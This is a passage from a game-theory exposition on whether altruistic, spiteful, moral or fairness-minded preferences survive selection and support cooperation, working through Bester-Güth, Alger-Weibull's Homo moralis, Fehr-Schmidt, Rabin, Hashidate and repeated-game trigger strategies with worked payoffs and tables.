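|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 16.88 | 14.06 | 63.42 | 62.33 |
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 14.69 | 18.37 | 64.27 | 65.74 |
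| 0.5 | 11.52 | 23.04 | 64.04 | 68.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 61.71 | 73.47 |

On the project, a weight of about 0.26 is best for the altruist, and he loses if his weight is above about 0.52. In the duopoly, any positive weight lowers the altruist's profit. A fully impartial firm shuts down, because its rival can earn the highest possible joint profit alone. A slightly spiteful firm gains, because its rival produces less.

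A selfish player would also like his partner to believe that he will put in 8.43. But if his partner then puts in 8.11, his own best response is only 8.03, so a partner who knows he is selfish won't believe him. An altruist prefers to put in 8.43, so his disposition commits him to that effort.

### Which preferences survive selection?

A preference that can raise its holder's material payoff might spread through a population. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which players inherit or copy preferences that determine their actions, and so their material payoffs. Preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common.

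Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, applied this approach to altruism. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes their model, in which random pairs play a game with payoffs of

$$x(m+ky-x),$$

and each player sees the other's altruism weight. The number $k$ measures how strongly one player's action raises the return to the other's. It is −1 in the duopoly and 0.5 on the project, with $m=12$ in both. A weight is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone has it, the few players with any other weight earn less.

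To find the stable weight, suppose almost everyone has weight $a$. Such a player's best response to a newcomer who plays $x$ is

$$y = \frac{m}{2}+\frac{k(1+a)}{2}\,x,$$

so if the newcomer raises $x$ by one unit, the other player changes $y$ by $k(1+a)/2$. Taking this reaction into account, the newcomer's material payoff changes at the rate

$$m+ky-2x+kx\cdot\frac{k(1+a)}{2}.$$

The newcomer doesn't calculate this. He has some weight $b$ and acts on it, choosing the $x$ at which

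$$m+ky-2x+b\,ky=0.$$

The weight $a$ can be stable only if a newcomer does best by having it too. With $b=a$ and $x=y$, both expressions must then be zero, which requires $a=k(1+a)/2$, or

$$a=\frac{k}{2-k}.$$

The stable weight equals the other player's reaction to a one-unit change. If a partner responds to each extra unit of effort with a third of a unit, selection favours caring about him a third as much as about oneself.

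Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1, so when $k$ is negative, the best available weight is 0. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?* (Bolle, 2000) and *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences* (Possajennikov, 2000) also allowed negative weights. Under the same formula, spite is then stable when $k$ is negative.

| k | Stable weight | Payoff of each, both selfish | Payoff of each, both at the stable weight | Payoff of each, both impartial |
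|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (duopoly) | −0.33 | 16 | 13.5 | 18 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | 23.04 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 0.5 (project) | 0.33 | 64 | 67.5 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 119 | 287 | 360 |

Selection leads to part of the gain from shared altruism with complements, but with substitutes it leaves everyone worse off than if they had stayed selfish. A spiteful newcomer gains at first because his selfish rivals cut back in response, but once everyone is spiteful, nobody cuts back. In Alger's example of people who fish in the same lake, a spiteful fisher takes more, which leads the others to take less.

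When an altruist and a selfish player meet on the project, the selfish player always earns more, yet altruism can still spread. In a large population, most selfish players meet each other and get 64, while a lone altruist gets 64.27. In a small population, each selfish player is more likely to meet the altruist, which raises the selfish players' average payoff. If pairs form at random, a single altruist earns more than the average selfish player only in a population of at least eight.

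Alger and Jörgen Weibull extended the result to any symmetric two-player game with smooth payoffs and a single equilibrium that changes smoothly with the players' weights. A stable weight must be positive if the players' actions are complements, negative if they are substitutes, and zero if neither player's action affects the other's best response. This holds whether the actions help or harm the other player. For example, contributions to a shared fund help everyone, but if one person's contribution makes the other's less valuable, each has a reason to be known as someone who contributes little.

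### Altruists who can choose whom to help

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when altruism is visible, each player may react to the other's preferences. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a moderate altruist cooperates with a selfish player, who exploits him. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the same altruist defects against selfish players but can cooperate with other altruists, so a lone altruist loses nothing and two altruists who meet can gain.

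Salahshour and Couzin simulated the evolution of such preferences in a population where everyone can see everyone else's weight. Players reproduced in proportion to their material payoffs, and a few offspring received random weights. Altruists invaded a selfish population. Players with higher weights cooperated more, but others also cooperated more with them, since many players refused to cooperate with selfish people. With a temptation payoff of 5, cooperation evolved when mutual cooperation paid more than 4. If defecting on a defector pays 1 more than cooperating with him, moderate altruists also stop cooperating with selfish people and start cooperating with each other when the payoff from mutual cooperation rises above 4.

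So a population with mixed preferences need not exploit its altruists the way the earlier population with convex welfare did. But Salahshour and Couzin call the ability to recognise others' preferences crucial.

### If players can't see each other's preferences

Suppose partners can't tell who is an altruist. In a selfish population, the selfish players put in 8 whoever they meet. A lone altruist with a weight of 0.2 puts in 8.4 and gets 63.84, while his partner gets 65.6. The altruist still loses directly by putting in more, but his partner no longer reacts to his altruism.

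*On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, by Possajennikov, shows that if players can't see each other's preferences, only selfish preferences are stable in games with quadratic payoffs like these. Spite then loses its advantage too. Alger reports that in a much wider class of games, including games with several equilibria, selfishness is stable against any preferences that lead to different behaviour. Alger's result requires a large population, because in a small one a single newcomer can change the others' expectations enough to change their behaviour.

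Real people can often judge each other's character to some extent, especially if they have known each other for years. But whenever visible altruism raises a player's payoff, pretending to be an altruist raises it more. If a selfish partner on the project could pass for someone with a weight of 0.2, the other partner would put in 8.11. The selfish partner could then put in 8.03 and get 64.43, slightly more than the real altruist's 64.27. As impostors become more common, a reputation for altruism becomes less valuable.

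*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) mentions two responses to this problem. Hopkins models altruistic behaviour as a costly signal that attracts better partners. Heller and Mohlin model preferences that evolve together with the ability to deceive others about them. In the paper's own model, people cannot see each other's preferences but can see who has chosen a moral AI. That choice may reveal something about the user, and it is also a commitment in itself.

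### When altruists meet altruists

Altruism can spread even if nobody can see it, as long as altruists meet each other more often than chance would predict. In a population that always defects in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1. Suppose a rare newcomer meets another newcomer with probability $\sigma$. If newcomers always cooperate, they average $3\sigma$, which is more than 1 if $\sigma$ is above 1/3. If they instead cooperate with a small probability $\varepsilon$, they average $1 - \varepsilon$ against a defector and about $1 + 3\varepsilon$ against another newcomer, so they do better than the defectors if $\sigma$ is above about 1/4.

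In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) call $\sigma$ the index of assortativity. For siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents, the index equals their relatedness (0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings). Assortativity can also come from culture. If graduates take their business values from their school, and 30% of them go into business with a former schoolmate while the rest find partners at random, the index is 0.3. If children adopt a parent's values with probability 0.8 and otherwise copy a random adult, the index is 0.32 for full siblings.

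Alger and Weibull then asked which preferences are stable if players can't see each other's preferences. They allowed almost any preferences, and the answer was a kind of moral concern. Write $g(x,y)$ for the material payoff of a player who plays $x$ against $y$. A person they call *Homo moralis* maximises

$$(1-\kappa)\,g(x,y)+\kappa\,g(x,x).$$

The first part is his actual payoff, and the second is the payoff he would get if the other player acted as he does. The number $\kappa$ is his degree of morality. At $\kappa=0$ he is selfish, and at $\kappa=1$ he does what would be best if everyone did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. Unlike an altruist, he doesn't value the other player's payoff.

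The stable degree of morality is equal to the index of assortativity. A rare newcomer who plays $z$ among residents who play $x$ averages

$$(1-\sigma)\,g(z,x)+\sigma\,g(z,z),$$

because he usually meets a resident but sometimes meets another newcomer. This is also what *Homo moralis* maximises when $\kappa=\sigma$. The residents have therefore already chosen the action that would be best for a newcomer, and nobody can do better by entering with a different one.

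In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, Alger and Weibull's formula gives *Homo moralis* a probability of cooperating of

$$\frac{4\kappa-1}{1+\kappa}$$

if $\kappa$ is between 1/4 and 2/3. Below this range he always defects, and above it he always cooperates. These are the same thresholds as for altruists, and the probability is the same as in the altruists' randomised equilibrium. The one-sided equilibria don't arise in this model, because everyone with the same preferences plays the same strategy.

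Half-siblings are exactly at the lower threshold and defect. Full siblings cooperate two-thirds of the time and average a payoff of 2.56. If their index of 0.5 also applies to newcomers, a newcomer who always defects averages 2.33 and one who always cooperates averages 2.5. Both are below 2.56, so neither newcomer can spread.

If players are more likely to meet their own kind and can also see each other's preferences, both effects operate. Alger reports that the stable altruism weight is then above relatedness if the players' actions are complements, below it if they are substitutes, and equal to it if neither action affects the other's best response. She suggests that generosity within families may therefore have evolved differently in different places. For example, Arctic whale hunters needed each other's effort, while in farming one relative's work may have made another's less necessary.

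### Morality or ordinary altruism?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, an altruist needs to put a weight of 1/3 on the other player's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator, and a weight of 1 to cooperate with a defector. *Homo moralis* needs a degree of morality of 1/2 to cooperate with a cooperator, because he values cooperating at 3 and defecting at $(1-\kappa)\,4+2\kappa$. He needs only 2/3 to cooperate with a defector, because he gives weight to the 3 points he would get if both cooperated.

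Morality can also solve a coordination problem that altruism can't. In the meeting-place game, altruists can remain at the first place, where they get 6 each. *Homo moralis* would get 1 if he alone switched to the second place and 8.5 if both players did, so he switches if $(1-\kappa)+8.5\kappa > 6$, or $\kappa > 2/3$. Two players with $\kappa$ above 2/3 therefore get 8.5 each.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen dispute the idea that selection favours morality over altruism. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (2020), they give a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main theorem. In the example, two people contribute to a shared fund, and the larger contribution counts for more. *Homo moralis* contributes 1.5 and gets 3.75. Newcomers who choose between 1.45 and 1.55 at random get about 3.751 on average, so they can invade. Akdeniz and colleagues consider this a minor failure that restricting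 the newcomers' preferences would repair.

*Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023) raises a broader objection about what "if everyone did the same" means for a player who randomises. It could mean that both players get the same result from one coin toss, or that each tosses a separate coin with the same odds. Under the first meaning, *Homo moralis* can behave quite differently from an altruist, but altruists then do better. In one version of the shared fund, *Homo moralis* always contributes 1.5, while altruists mix smaller and larger contributions and earn more whatever their share of the population. If randomising isn't allowed, there may be no equilibrium, and *Homo moralis* then counts as stable only because there are no payoffs to compare.

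Under the second meaning, newcomers can't do better than *Homo moralis*. But every equilibrium between two *Homo moralis* players is also an equilibrium between two altruists whose weight equals the index of assortativity. Alger and Weibull use this meaning for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so both types cooperate with the same probability there.

Altruists can also have other equilibria, which newcomers can invade. With an index of 0.8 and payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, altruists with a weight of 0.8 can end up in mutual defection, earning 2 points each. Newcomers who always cooperate average 2.4 and can spread. Alger makes a similar point with a Stag Hunt, where altruists may settle on a randomised equilibrium that newcomers can invade. This supports her view that moral preferences are more robust. But altruists who settle on the same equilibrium as *Homo moralis* are equally protected from invasion,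 so the theory doesn't show that selection would replace them.

Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that hidden preferences and assortative meetings explain human morality. Humans aren't unusual among animals in how closely related their neighbours are, and people apply moral standards to strangers. People are also better than other animals at working out what others want, so hidden preferences are a less natural assumption for humans.

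### Players who don't react

A visible disposition benefits a player only if the other player responds to it. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton use Bester and Güth's game to study what happens if some players always take the same action. Players can see each other's preferences or fixed actions.

A spiteful rival gains no advantage against a firm that always makes 4 units. With a weight of −1/3, the rival makes 4.67 units and earns 15.56, less than the 16 it would earn by making 4. On the project, a partner who always puts in 8 does not put in more in response to an altruist. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that once fixed actions are possible, selection can sustain either a population with the weight $k/(2-k)$ or one that always plays the selfish equilibrium action. Neither population is fully stable, because each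 has rivals that do equally well and can spread by chance.

Working out a best response to each opponent takes more effort than repeating one action. If this effort reduces a player's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the selfish equilibrium action every time.

The result can reverse when players face several games. A player with fixed actions needs a separate action for each game or must use an unsuitable one in some games, while a player with an altruism weight can use the same weight in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players who faced two games, one with $k=0.5$ and one with $k=-0.5$. When the penalty for each separate action was large enough, players with a single nonzero weight took over the population. If the two games were equally common, that weight was positive.

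The players' total payoff was then the highest in the simulations when at most 70% of the games had $k=-0.5$. When 90% did, the total was close to the lowest. The cost per action had to be up to about 150 times the cost of working out best responses. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge this may look unrealistic, but argue that learning a new rule for every situation could well cost more than developing a general way of reasoning once.

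Complexity costs also affect the "secret handshake" argument that selection should lead to efficient outcomes. In this argument, newcomers who can recognise each other treat the existing players exactly as those players treat one another, but cooperate among themselves. They lose nothing against the existing players and gain whenever they meet each other. Earlier work shows that if players can see each other's preferences and any preferences are possible, the secret handshake rules out every inefficient stable outcome, including the stable weights in Bester and Güth's game. But the newcomers need a more complicated strategy. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in a single game, even a small cost for this added complexity stops newcomers from invading a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action. They conjecture that a large enough cost would also stop newcomers when players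 face several games.

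## What changes if players care about fairness or intentions, or are unsure of one another?

A player with a fixed altruism weight cares about the other player equally whether he is behind or ahead. Many people instead mind being behind much more than being ahead, or help only those who help them. For each attitude, we can ask whether mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and whether mutual defection remains one. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

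### Dislike of unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others. With two players, such a person maximises

$$U_i = x_i-\alpha\max(x_j-x_i,\,0)-\beta\max(x_i-x_j,\,0).$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how much a player minds being behind, and $\beta$ how much he minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than $\alpha$. A player who is ahead and has $\beta=0.5$ doesn't mind whether he keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. At $\beta=1$ he would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce his lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They put no upper limit on $\alpha$. A player who is behind and has $\alpha=4$ would pay a dollar to make the other player lose 1.25.

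This is equivalent to an altruism weight that changes sign. A player puts a weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ on the other's payoff when ahead, and a spiteful weight of $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ when behind.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator brings 5 points and a lead of 5, for a utility of $5-5\beta$. Cooperating brings 3 points and no lead, so it is a best response if $\beta$ is at least 0.4. That corresponds to an altruism weight of 2/3, the same threshold as before. But cooperating with a defector gives a utility of $-5\alpha$, while defecting gives 1, so defection is the best response to defection however much the player dislikes inequality.

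Two players with $\beta$ above 0.4 are thus in an assurance game, and each needs to be fairly sure of the other. If the other cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating is worthwhile only if

$$q\ge\frac{1+5\alpha}{5\alpha+5\beta-1}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, this is 87.5%. No values within Fehr and Schmidt's limits bring it down to 2/3.

In a larger group, a player compares himself with each of the others and averages the results. Fehr and Schmidt point out that one selfish member can stop everyone from contributing to a shared fund. Suppose three people can each keep 1 unit or contribute it, and the fund multiplies contributions by 1.5 and pays them out equally. If all three have $\alpha=\beta=0.6$, full contribution is an equilibrium because each gets 1.5, while someone who kept his unit would get 2 but have a utility of only 1.4 from being 1 ahead of both others.

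If a selfish person replaces one of them, he keeps his unit. If the other two contribute, they get 1 each and he gets 2. Being behind him lowers their utility to 0.7. A contributor who stops gets 1.5, level with the selfish person and ahead of the remaining contributor, for a utility of 1.2. So one contributor stops, the other stops too, and all three get 1. Two ordinary altruists with weights above 0.5 would have kept contributing. They would have got the same 1 each, and the selfish person would have got 2.

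### Concern for the total and for the worst off

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, doubt that people who are behind generally want to pull others down. They suggest that people like everyone to have more, and especially whoever has least. Without any reciprocity, a player in their model maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{own payoff}+\lambda\,\big[\delta\times\text{lowest payoff}+(1-\delta)\times\text{total payoff}\big].$$

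Here $\lambda$ is the player's concern for the common good, and $\delta$ is how much of that concern is for the worst-off player. When $\delta=0$, he is an ordinary altruist with weight $\lambda$. The table shows how large $\lambda$ must be for him to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Share of concern for the worst off, δ | λ needed to cooperate with a cooperator | λ needed to cooperate with a defector |
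|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | never |

Concern for the worst off discourages both defecting on a cooperator, which cuts the lowest payoff from 3 to 0, and cooperating with a defector, which cuts it from 1 to 0. When $\delta$ is above 0.5, players with moderate concern want to make the same choice as each other. When $\delta$ is below 0.5, they want to make opposite choices, like the moderate altruists who split into a cooperator and a defector.

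Charness and Rabin then add reciprocity. Each player uses the others' actions to judge whether they care about the common good as much as he expects a decent person to. He cares less about anyone who falls short, and may even want to hurt them. Suppose two players have $\lambda=0.6$ and $\delta=0.25$, so each would normally cooperate whatever the other did. If each player's concern drops to 0.3 when he expects the other to defect, he will defect too, so mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again. Charness and Rabin call this a "concern-withdrawal" equilibrium.

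The effect of reciprocity depends on the standard of decency. If the standard is no higher than the players' actual concern for one another, every equilibrium of the model without reciprocity remains an equilibrium, though there may also be worse ones. If the standard is very high, even players who care a good deal fall short of it, and the bad outcomes may be the only equilibria.

### Altruism towards altruists

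In Levine (1998), *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, a player's concern depends on the other player's character. If the two players' own levels of altruism are $a_1$ and $a_2$, player 1 puts a weight of

$$\frac{a_1+m\,a_2}{1+m}$$

on player 2's payoff. Levels of altruism lie between −1 and 1, and $m$ lies between 0 and 1. At $m=0$ the weight is fixed, and at $m=1$ it is the average of the two players' levels.

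Two players with the same level $a$ put a weight of $a$ on each other, so they behave like ordinary altruists. An ordinary altruist with a weight of 0.4 cooperates with a selfish player and gets 0. But with $m=1$, a player with $a=0.4$ puts a weight of only 0.2 on a selfish player, which is too low for him to cooperate with a defector, so both defect and get 1. When he meets someone like himself, the weight is still 0.4, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium, and the two average 2.1 points if they randomise.

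Strong altruists don't get this protection. A player with an altruism level of 0.8 still puts a weight of 0.4 on a selfish partner's payoff, enough to cooperate when he defects. The selfish partner also puts a weight of 0.4 on the altruist's payoff, so there is a second equilibrium in which the selfish player cooperates and the altruist defects.

In Levine's model, players don't know how altruistic or spiteful their opponents are and have to infer it from their actions. In bargaining, for example, a demand for most of the money suggests spite. Even a fairly altruistic person may then reject it, leaving both with less money. Because players care whether their opponents are nice people, the theory needs no general definition of fair play, which Levine considers an advantage.

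### Kindness in return for kindness

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, does define fair play. His players judge an action by comparing it with what the other person could have done. Suppose player $i$ expects player $j$ to choose a certain action. His own choice then determines $j$'s payoff $x_j$, and his kindness is

$$f_i=\frac{x_j-x_j^{\text{fair}}}{x_j^{\max}-x_j^{\min}}.$$

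The maximum and minimum are the most and least $i$ could give $j$. The fair payoff is halfway between the most and least $i$ could give $j$ through efficient choices, which are those $i$ couldn't change without making one of them worse off. If $j$ cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, $i$ can give $j$ either 3 or 0, so the fair payoff is 1.5. Cooperating therefore has a kindness of +½, and defecting has a kindness of −½. If $j$ defects, $i$ can give $j$ either 5 or 1, so the fair payoff is 3 and the kindness values are the same.

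Player $i$ maximises

$$U_i=x_i+\tilde f_j\,(1+f_i),$$

where $\tilde f_j$ is how kind he believes $j$ is being to him. If $\tilde f_j$ is positive, being kind raises his utility, and if it is negative, being unkind does. A fairness equilibrium is a pair of strategies that maximise each player's utility when both are right about what the other is doing and about what the other expects.

The size of the payoffs now matters, so we multiply all four by $X$. If both players expect mutual cooperation, cooperating gives a utility of $3X+0.75$ and defecting gives $5X+0.25$. Mutual cooperation is therefore a fairness equilibrium only if $X$ is at most ¼, which means payoffs of at most 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If both expect mutual defection, defecting gives $X-0.25$ and cooperating gives −0.75, so mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium for any positive $X$.

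Rabin intended concern for fairness to fade as the stakes rise. In his example, one person proposes how to split some money, and a second person can reject the split and leave both with nothing. He suggests that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, but the vast majority would accept a million dollars out of ten million. He doesn't specify the units of the payoffs, so the threshold of ¼ isn't an amount of money.

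Intentions matter in this model even when they don't change the outcome. If player 2 has no choice but to cooperate, his kindness is zero, and player 1 defects whatever the stakes. An altruist with a weight of 0.8 would cooperate whether or not player 2 had a choice.

Beliefs have to appear in the utility function because a player's response to an action may depend on why he thinks the other player chose it. Rabin's example is a couple who would rather go out together than separately, although he prefers the opera and she prefers boxing. If he thinks she is going to the boxing because she expects to meet him there, he goes too. If he thinks she is going even though she expects him at the opera, he concludes that she is spoiling both their evenings rather than give in, and he may go to the opera out of resentment. Her action is the same in both cases, so payoffs that depend only on actions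 could not make both responses strictly best for him.

In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, a fixed altruism weight can make both mutual cooperation and mutual defection equilibria. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, for example, both are equilibria for two altruists with a weight of 0.5. Rabin argues that this can't happen. He is right about his own example, with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0, because anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator there would also cooperate with a defector.

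Reciprocity can also leave both players worse off than if they were selfish. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve they get 1 each, and if neither does they get −2 each. If only one swerves, he gets 0 and the other gets 2. Selfish drivers have two equilibria without randomising, and one driver swerves in each. In Rabin's model, with all payoffs cut to a fifth, a driver would rather crash than swerve for someone who is being unkind to him. The only equilibria without randomising are then both drivers swerving and neither swerving. If neither swerves, both get less than either driver would in the selfish equilibria.

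Rabin acknowledges that his model leaves out gratitude for trust. Suppose one partner can dissolve a business so that each gets 5, or leave his money in and let the other decide whether to share 12 equally or keep it all. Leaving the money in isn't kind by Rabin's definition, since the first partner hopes to gain from it too. The second partner therefore has no kindness to return and keeps the 12, so the first dissolves the business. An ordinary altruist with a weight below 1 would also keep the 12, because by sharing he would lose exactly as much as his partner gained. Someone who dislikes being ahead would share if $\beta$ were at least 0.5, and each partner would then get 6 instead of 5.

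### Exploitation and the second equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between two players of any kind in the table below. The kinds differ in whether mutual defection is also an equilibrium and in a player's payoff against a selfish opponent.

| Preferences | Is mutual defection also an equilibrium? | Payoff against a selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed altruism weight of 0.8 | No | 0 |
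| Fehr and Schmidt, β = 0.5 | Yes | 1 |
| Charness and Rabin without reciprocity, λ = 0.6, δ = 0.25 | No | 0 |
| Charness and Rabin without reciprocity, λ = 0.6, δ = 0.75 | Yes | 1 |
| Levine, a = 0.8, m = 1 | No | 0 or 5, without randomising |
| Rabin, payoffs cut to a fifth | Yes | 0.2 (a fifth of 1) |

Players who respond only to each other's actions can't avoid this trade-off. To protect himself from a selfish player, a player must answer defection with defection, but if both players do that, mutual defection is an equilibrium between them. Levine's moderate altruists partly escape the trade-off because they respond to what kind of player they face. But they need to know what kind that is, and even then they don't reliably reach mutual cooperation.

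In a related result, Rabin proved that every two-player game in his model has at least one fairness equilibrium in which neither player is kind to the other. This is because kindness always involves giving something up, so self-interest can tempt a player to be unkind to someone kind but never to be kind to someone unkind. The proof requires a slightly smoother measure of kindness than the one above.

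The bad equilibrium can disappear if one player moves first. Suppose the second player sees the first player's choice and is known to dislike inequality, with $\beta=0.5$. He would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so even a selfish first player would cooperate, because he would get 3 instead of 1. If the second player were an ordinary altruist with a weight of 0.8, he would cooperate in either case, so a selfish first player would defect and get 5. If a selfish first player isn't sure what the second is like but can get a certain 1 point by defecting, he will cooperate only if he thinks there is at least a one in three chance that his cooperation will be returned.

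In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen used this kind of conditional preference to argue that selfish people would do well to act as if they weren't selfish. Suppose both players really want as many points as possible but act as if they preferred mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If each is assured that the other will cooperate, both cooperate and get 3 points, whereas if they acted on their real preferences, both would defect and get 1. Sen also considered people who act as if they wanted to cooperate whatever the other did. They need no assurance, but someone who acts selfishly can exploit them.

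Sen compares ways both players might behave. This comparison doesn't give either player a selfish reason to cooperate, since a player who expects the other to cooperate would still get 5 by defecting. Sen therefore distinguished what people want from the preferences they think they ought to act on.

### Not knowing how much the other cares

Real players seldom know each other's altruism weights. In Hashidate's model, each player knows only his own weight and has a belief about the other's. All that matters for his choice is the probability $q$ that the other will cooperate. He cooperates if his own weight is at least

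$$a^*(q)=\frac{q(T-R)+(1-q)(P-S)}{q(R-S)+(1-q)(T-P)}.$$

The numerator is what he expects to lose by cooperating, and the denominator is what he expects the other player to gain. If the players' beliefs are correct, $q$ must also equal the share of people whose weights are above this cutoff.

Suppose people's weights range evenly from 0 to 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cutoff is $(1+q)/(4-q)$. In the only equilibrium where everyone uses the same cutoff, it is 0.45, so 55% of people cooperate. Cooperators average 1.65 points and defectors 3.20. Both averages are higher than the 1 point everyone would get if all were selfish, although a cooperator who meets a defector still gets 0. When players knew each other's weights, one of them could be stuck as the sole cooperator. Here cooperators don't know whom they will meet, and they meet other cooperators often enough to gain on average.

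With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the cutoff is $(2-q)/(2+q)$, which falls as players expect more cooperation. There can therefore be several equilibria even if the people and their correct beliefs about one another's weights stay the same. In Hashidate's example, which is this game with 2 subtracted from every payoff, weights are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. If people expect nobody to cooperate, the cutoff is 1 and nobody does. If they expect everyone to cooperate, the cutoff is 1/3 and everyone does.

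The uncooperative equilibrium in this example is fragile. If people expect even 10% to cooperate, 14% will want to. If they then expect 14%, 20% will want to, and so on until everyone cooperates.

Adding less altruistic people reverses the process. Suppose weights in the same game range evenly from 0 to 1. If people expect everyone to cooperate, two-thirds of them will. If they expect two-thirds to cooperate, only half will, and if they expect half, only 40% will. The share keeps falling until nobody cooperates. That is the only equilibrium, even though two-thirds of these people would cooperate if they were sure their partners would.

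Both equilibria can be stable if most people have similar weights. Suppose 90% of people have a weight of 0.6 and 10% are selfish. Someone with a weight of 0.6 cooperates if he expects at least half of people to do so. So everyone may defect and get 2, or the 90% may cooperate. If they cooperate, they average 2.7 and the selfish average 3.8, so both groups do better on average than if everyone defected.

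Hashidate doesn't require players' beliefs to agree or be correct. The effect of a mistake depends on the game. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, players with a weight of 0.5 want to match each other, so two who are too optimistic will cooperate and get 3 each. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each wants to do the opposite of the other, so two optimists defect and get 1 each, while two pessimists cooperate and get 3 each.

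Hashidate also looks for several equilibria among people who dislike inequality. In his example, again with the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 shifted down by 2, either nobody cooperates or about 86% do, with an unstable equilibrium at 39%. But he spreads $\beta$ evenly from 0 to 3 across players, so two-thirds of them would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, a preference Fehr and Schmidt ruled out. If $\beta$ is instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

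### Doubting one's own beliefs

A player may also suspect that his beliefs about others are wrong. Hashidate represents this with a method from robust control, in which a player values each choice as

$$\min_{\mu}\;\big[\text{expected utility under }\mu+\theta\,D(\mu\,\|\,\bar\mu)\big].$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the player's best guess about the other's altruism, $\mu$ is a possible alternative, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The player acts on a pessimistic alternative, with a penalty for moving far from his best guess. The number $\theta$ is his confidence in that guess. If $\theta$ is very large, he sticks to his best guess, and if it is close to zero, he considers only the worst case.

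Hashidate concludes that cooperation breaks down when confidence falls too low, even if the best guess is correct. His main example has payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, with weights spread evenly from 0.11 to 1. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect will cooperate if their own weight is above 0.43. Hashidate treats cooperation as viable if a player thinks the other's weight is more likely than not to be above this cutoff. Under the best guess, this probability is 64%. It falls as confidence does, to 57% at $\theta=20$, below half when $\theta$ is less than about 10.3, and 36% at $\theta=5$.

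As Hashidate says, this test is a shortcut, because it ignores how the other player's expectations affect that player's choice. In this example it also gets the direction wrong. The temptation to exploit a cooperator is 5 and the loss from cooperating with a defector is only 1, so by Hashidate's cutoff formula, a player who expects less cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate. The cutoff is 0.56 if the other player has a 64% chance of cooperating, and 0.32 if the chance is 36%. A player with an altruism weight of 0.4 would therefore cooperate at the lower chance but defect at the higher one.

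Doubt does undermine cooperation when the loss from cooperating with a defector is larger than the temptation. In the population where 90% have a weight of 0.6 and the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, an altruist who cooperates gets a utility of 4.8 if the other player cooperates and 2.4 if the other player defects. If he defects, he gets 4 or 3.2. Cooperating gives him more on average but less in the worst case. If $\theta$ is below about 0.73, he defects even though his best guess, that 90% of people will cooperate, is correct. If all the altruists are this doubtful, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 2.

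## How does repeated play turn concessions into an exchange?

Until now, the players have met only once, so every concession had to come from their preferences. If the same players keep meeting, even a selfish player may concede, because the other player can make his next move depend on the concession.

### Trigger strategies and tit for tat

Suppose two selfish players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and no round is fixed as the last. Each multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, when comparing it with this round's. The discount factor can reflect impatience, the risk that the players won't meet again, or both. For example, if the players care equally about every round but have a 10% chance of parting after each one, δ is 0.9.

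A player with a trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects, then punishes. In the harshest version, grim trigger, he defects in every later round. If both players use it, a player who defects gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round. A loss repeated in every later round matters as much as a single loss today that is δ/(1−δ) times as large, so cooperating is worthwhile if

$$T-R \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(R-P), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

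In this game, the discount factor must be at least 0.5. The threat is credible because mutual defection is already an equilibrium, so neither player gains by ending the punishment alone.

Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and copies the partner after that, is milder. Axelrod (2000) uses it to illustrate how the "shadow of the future" can support cooperation even among egoists. Someone facing tit for tat can defect once, accept one round of retaliation, and go back to cooperating. He gains T − R now and loses R − S in the next round, so this is unprofitable only if

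$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{R-S},$$

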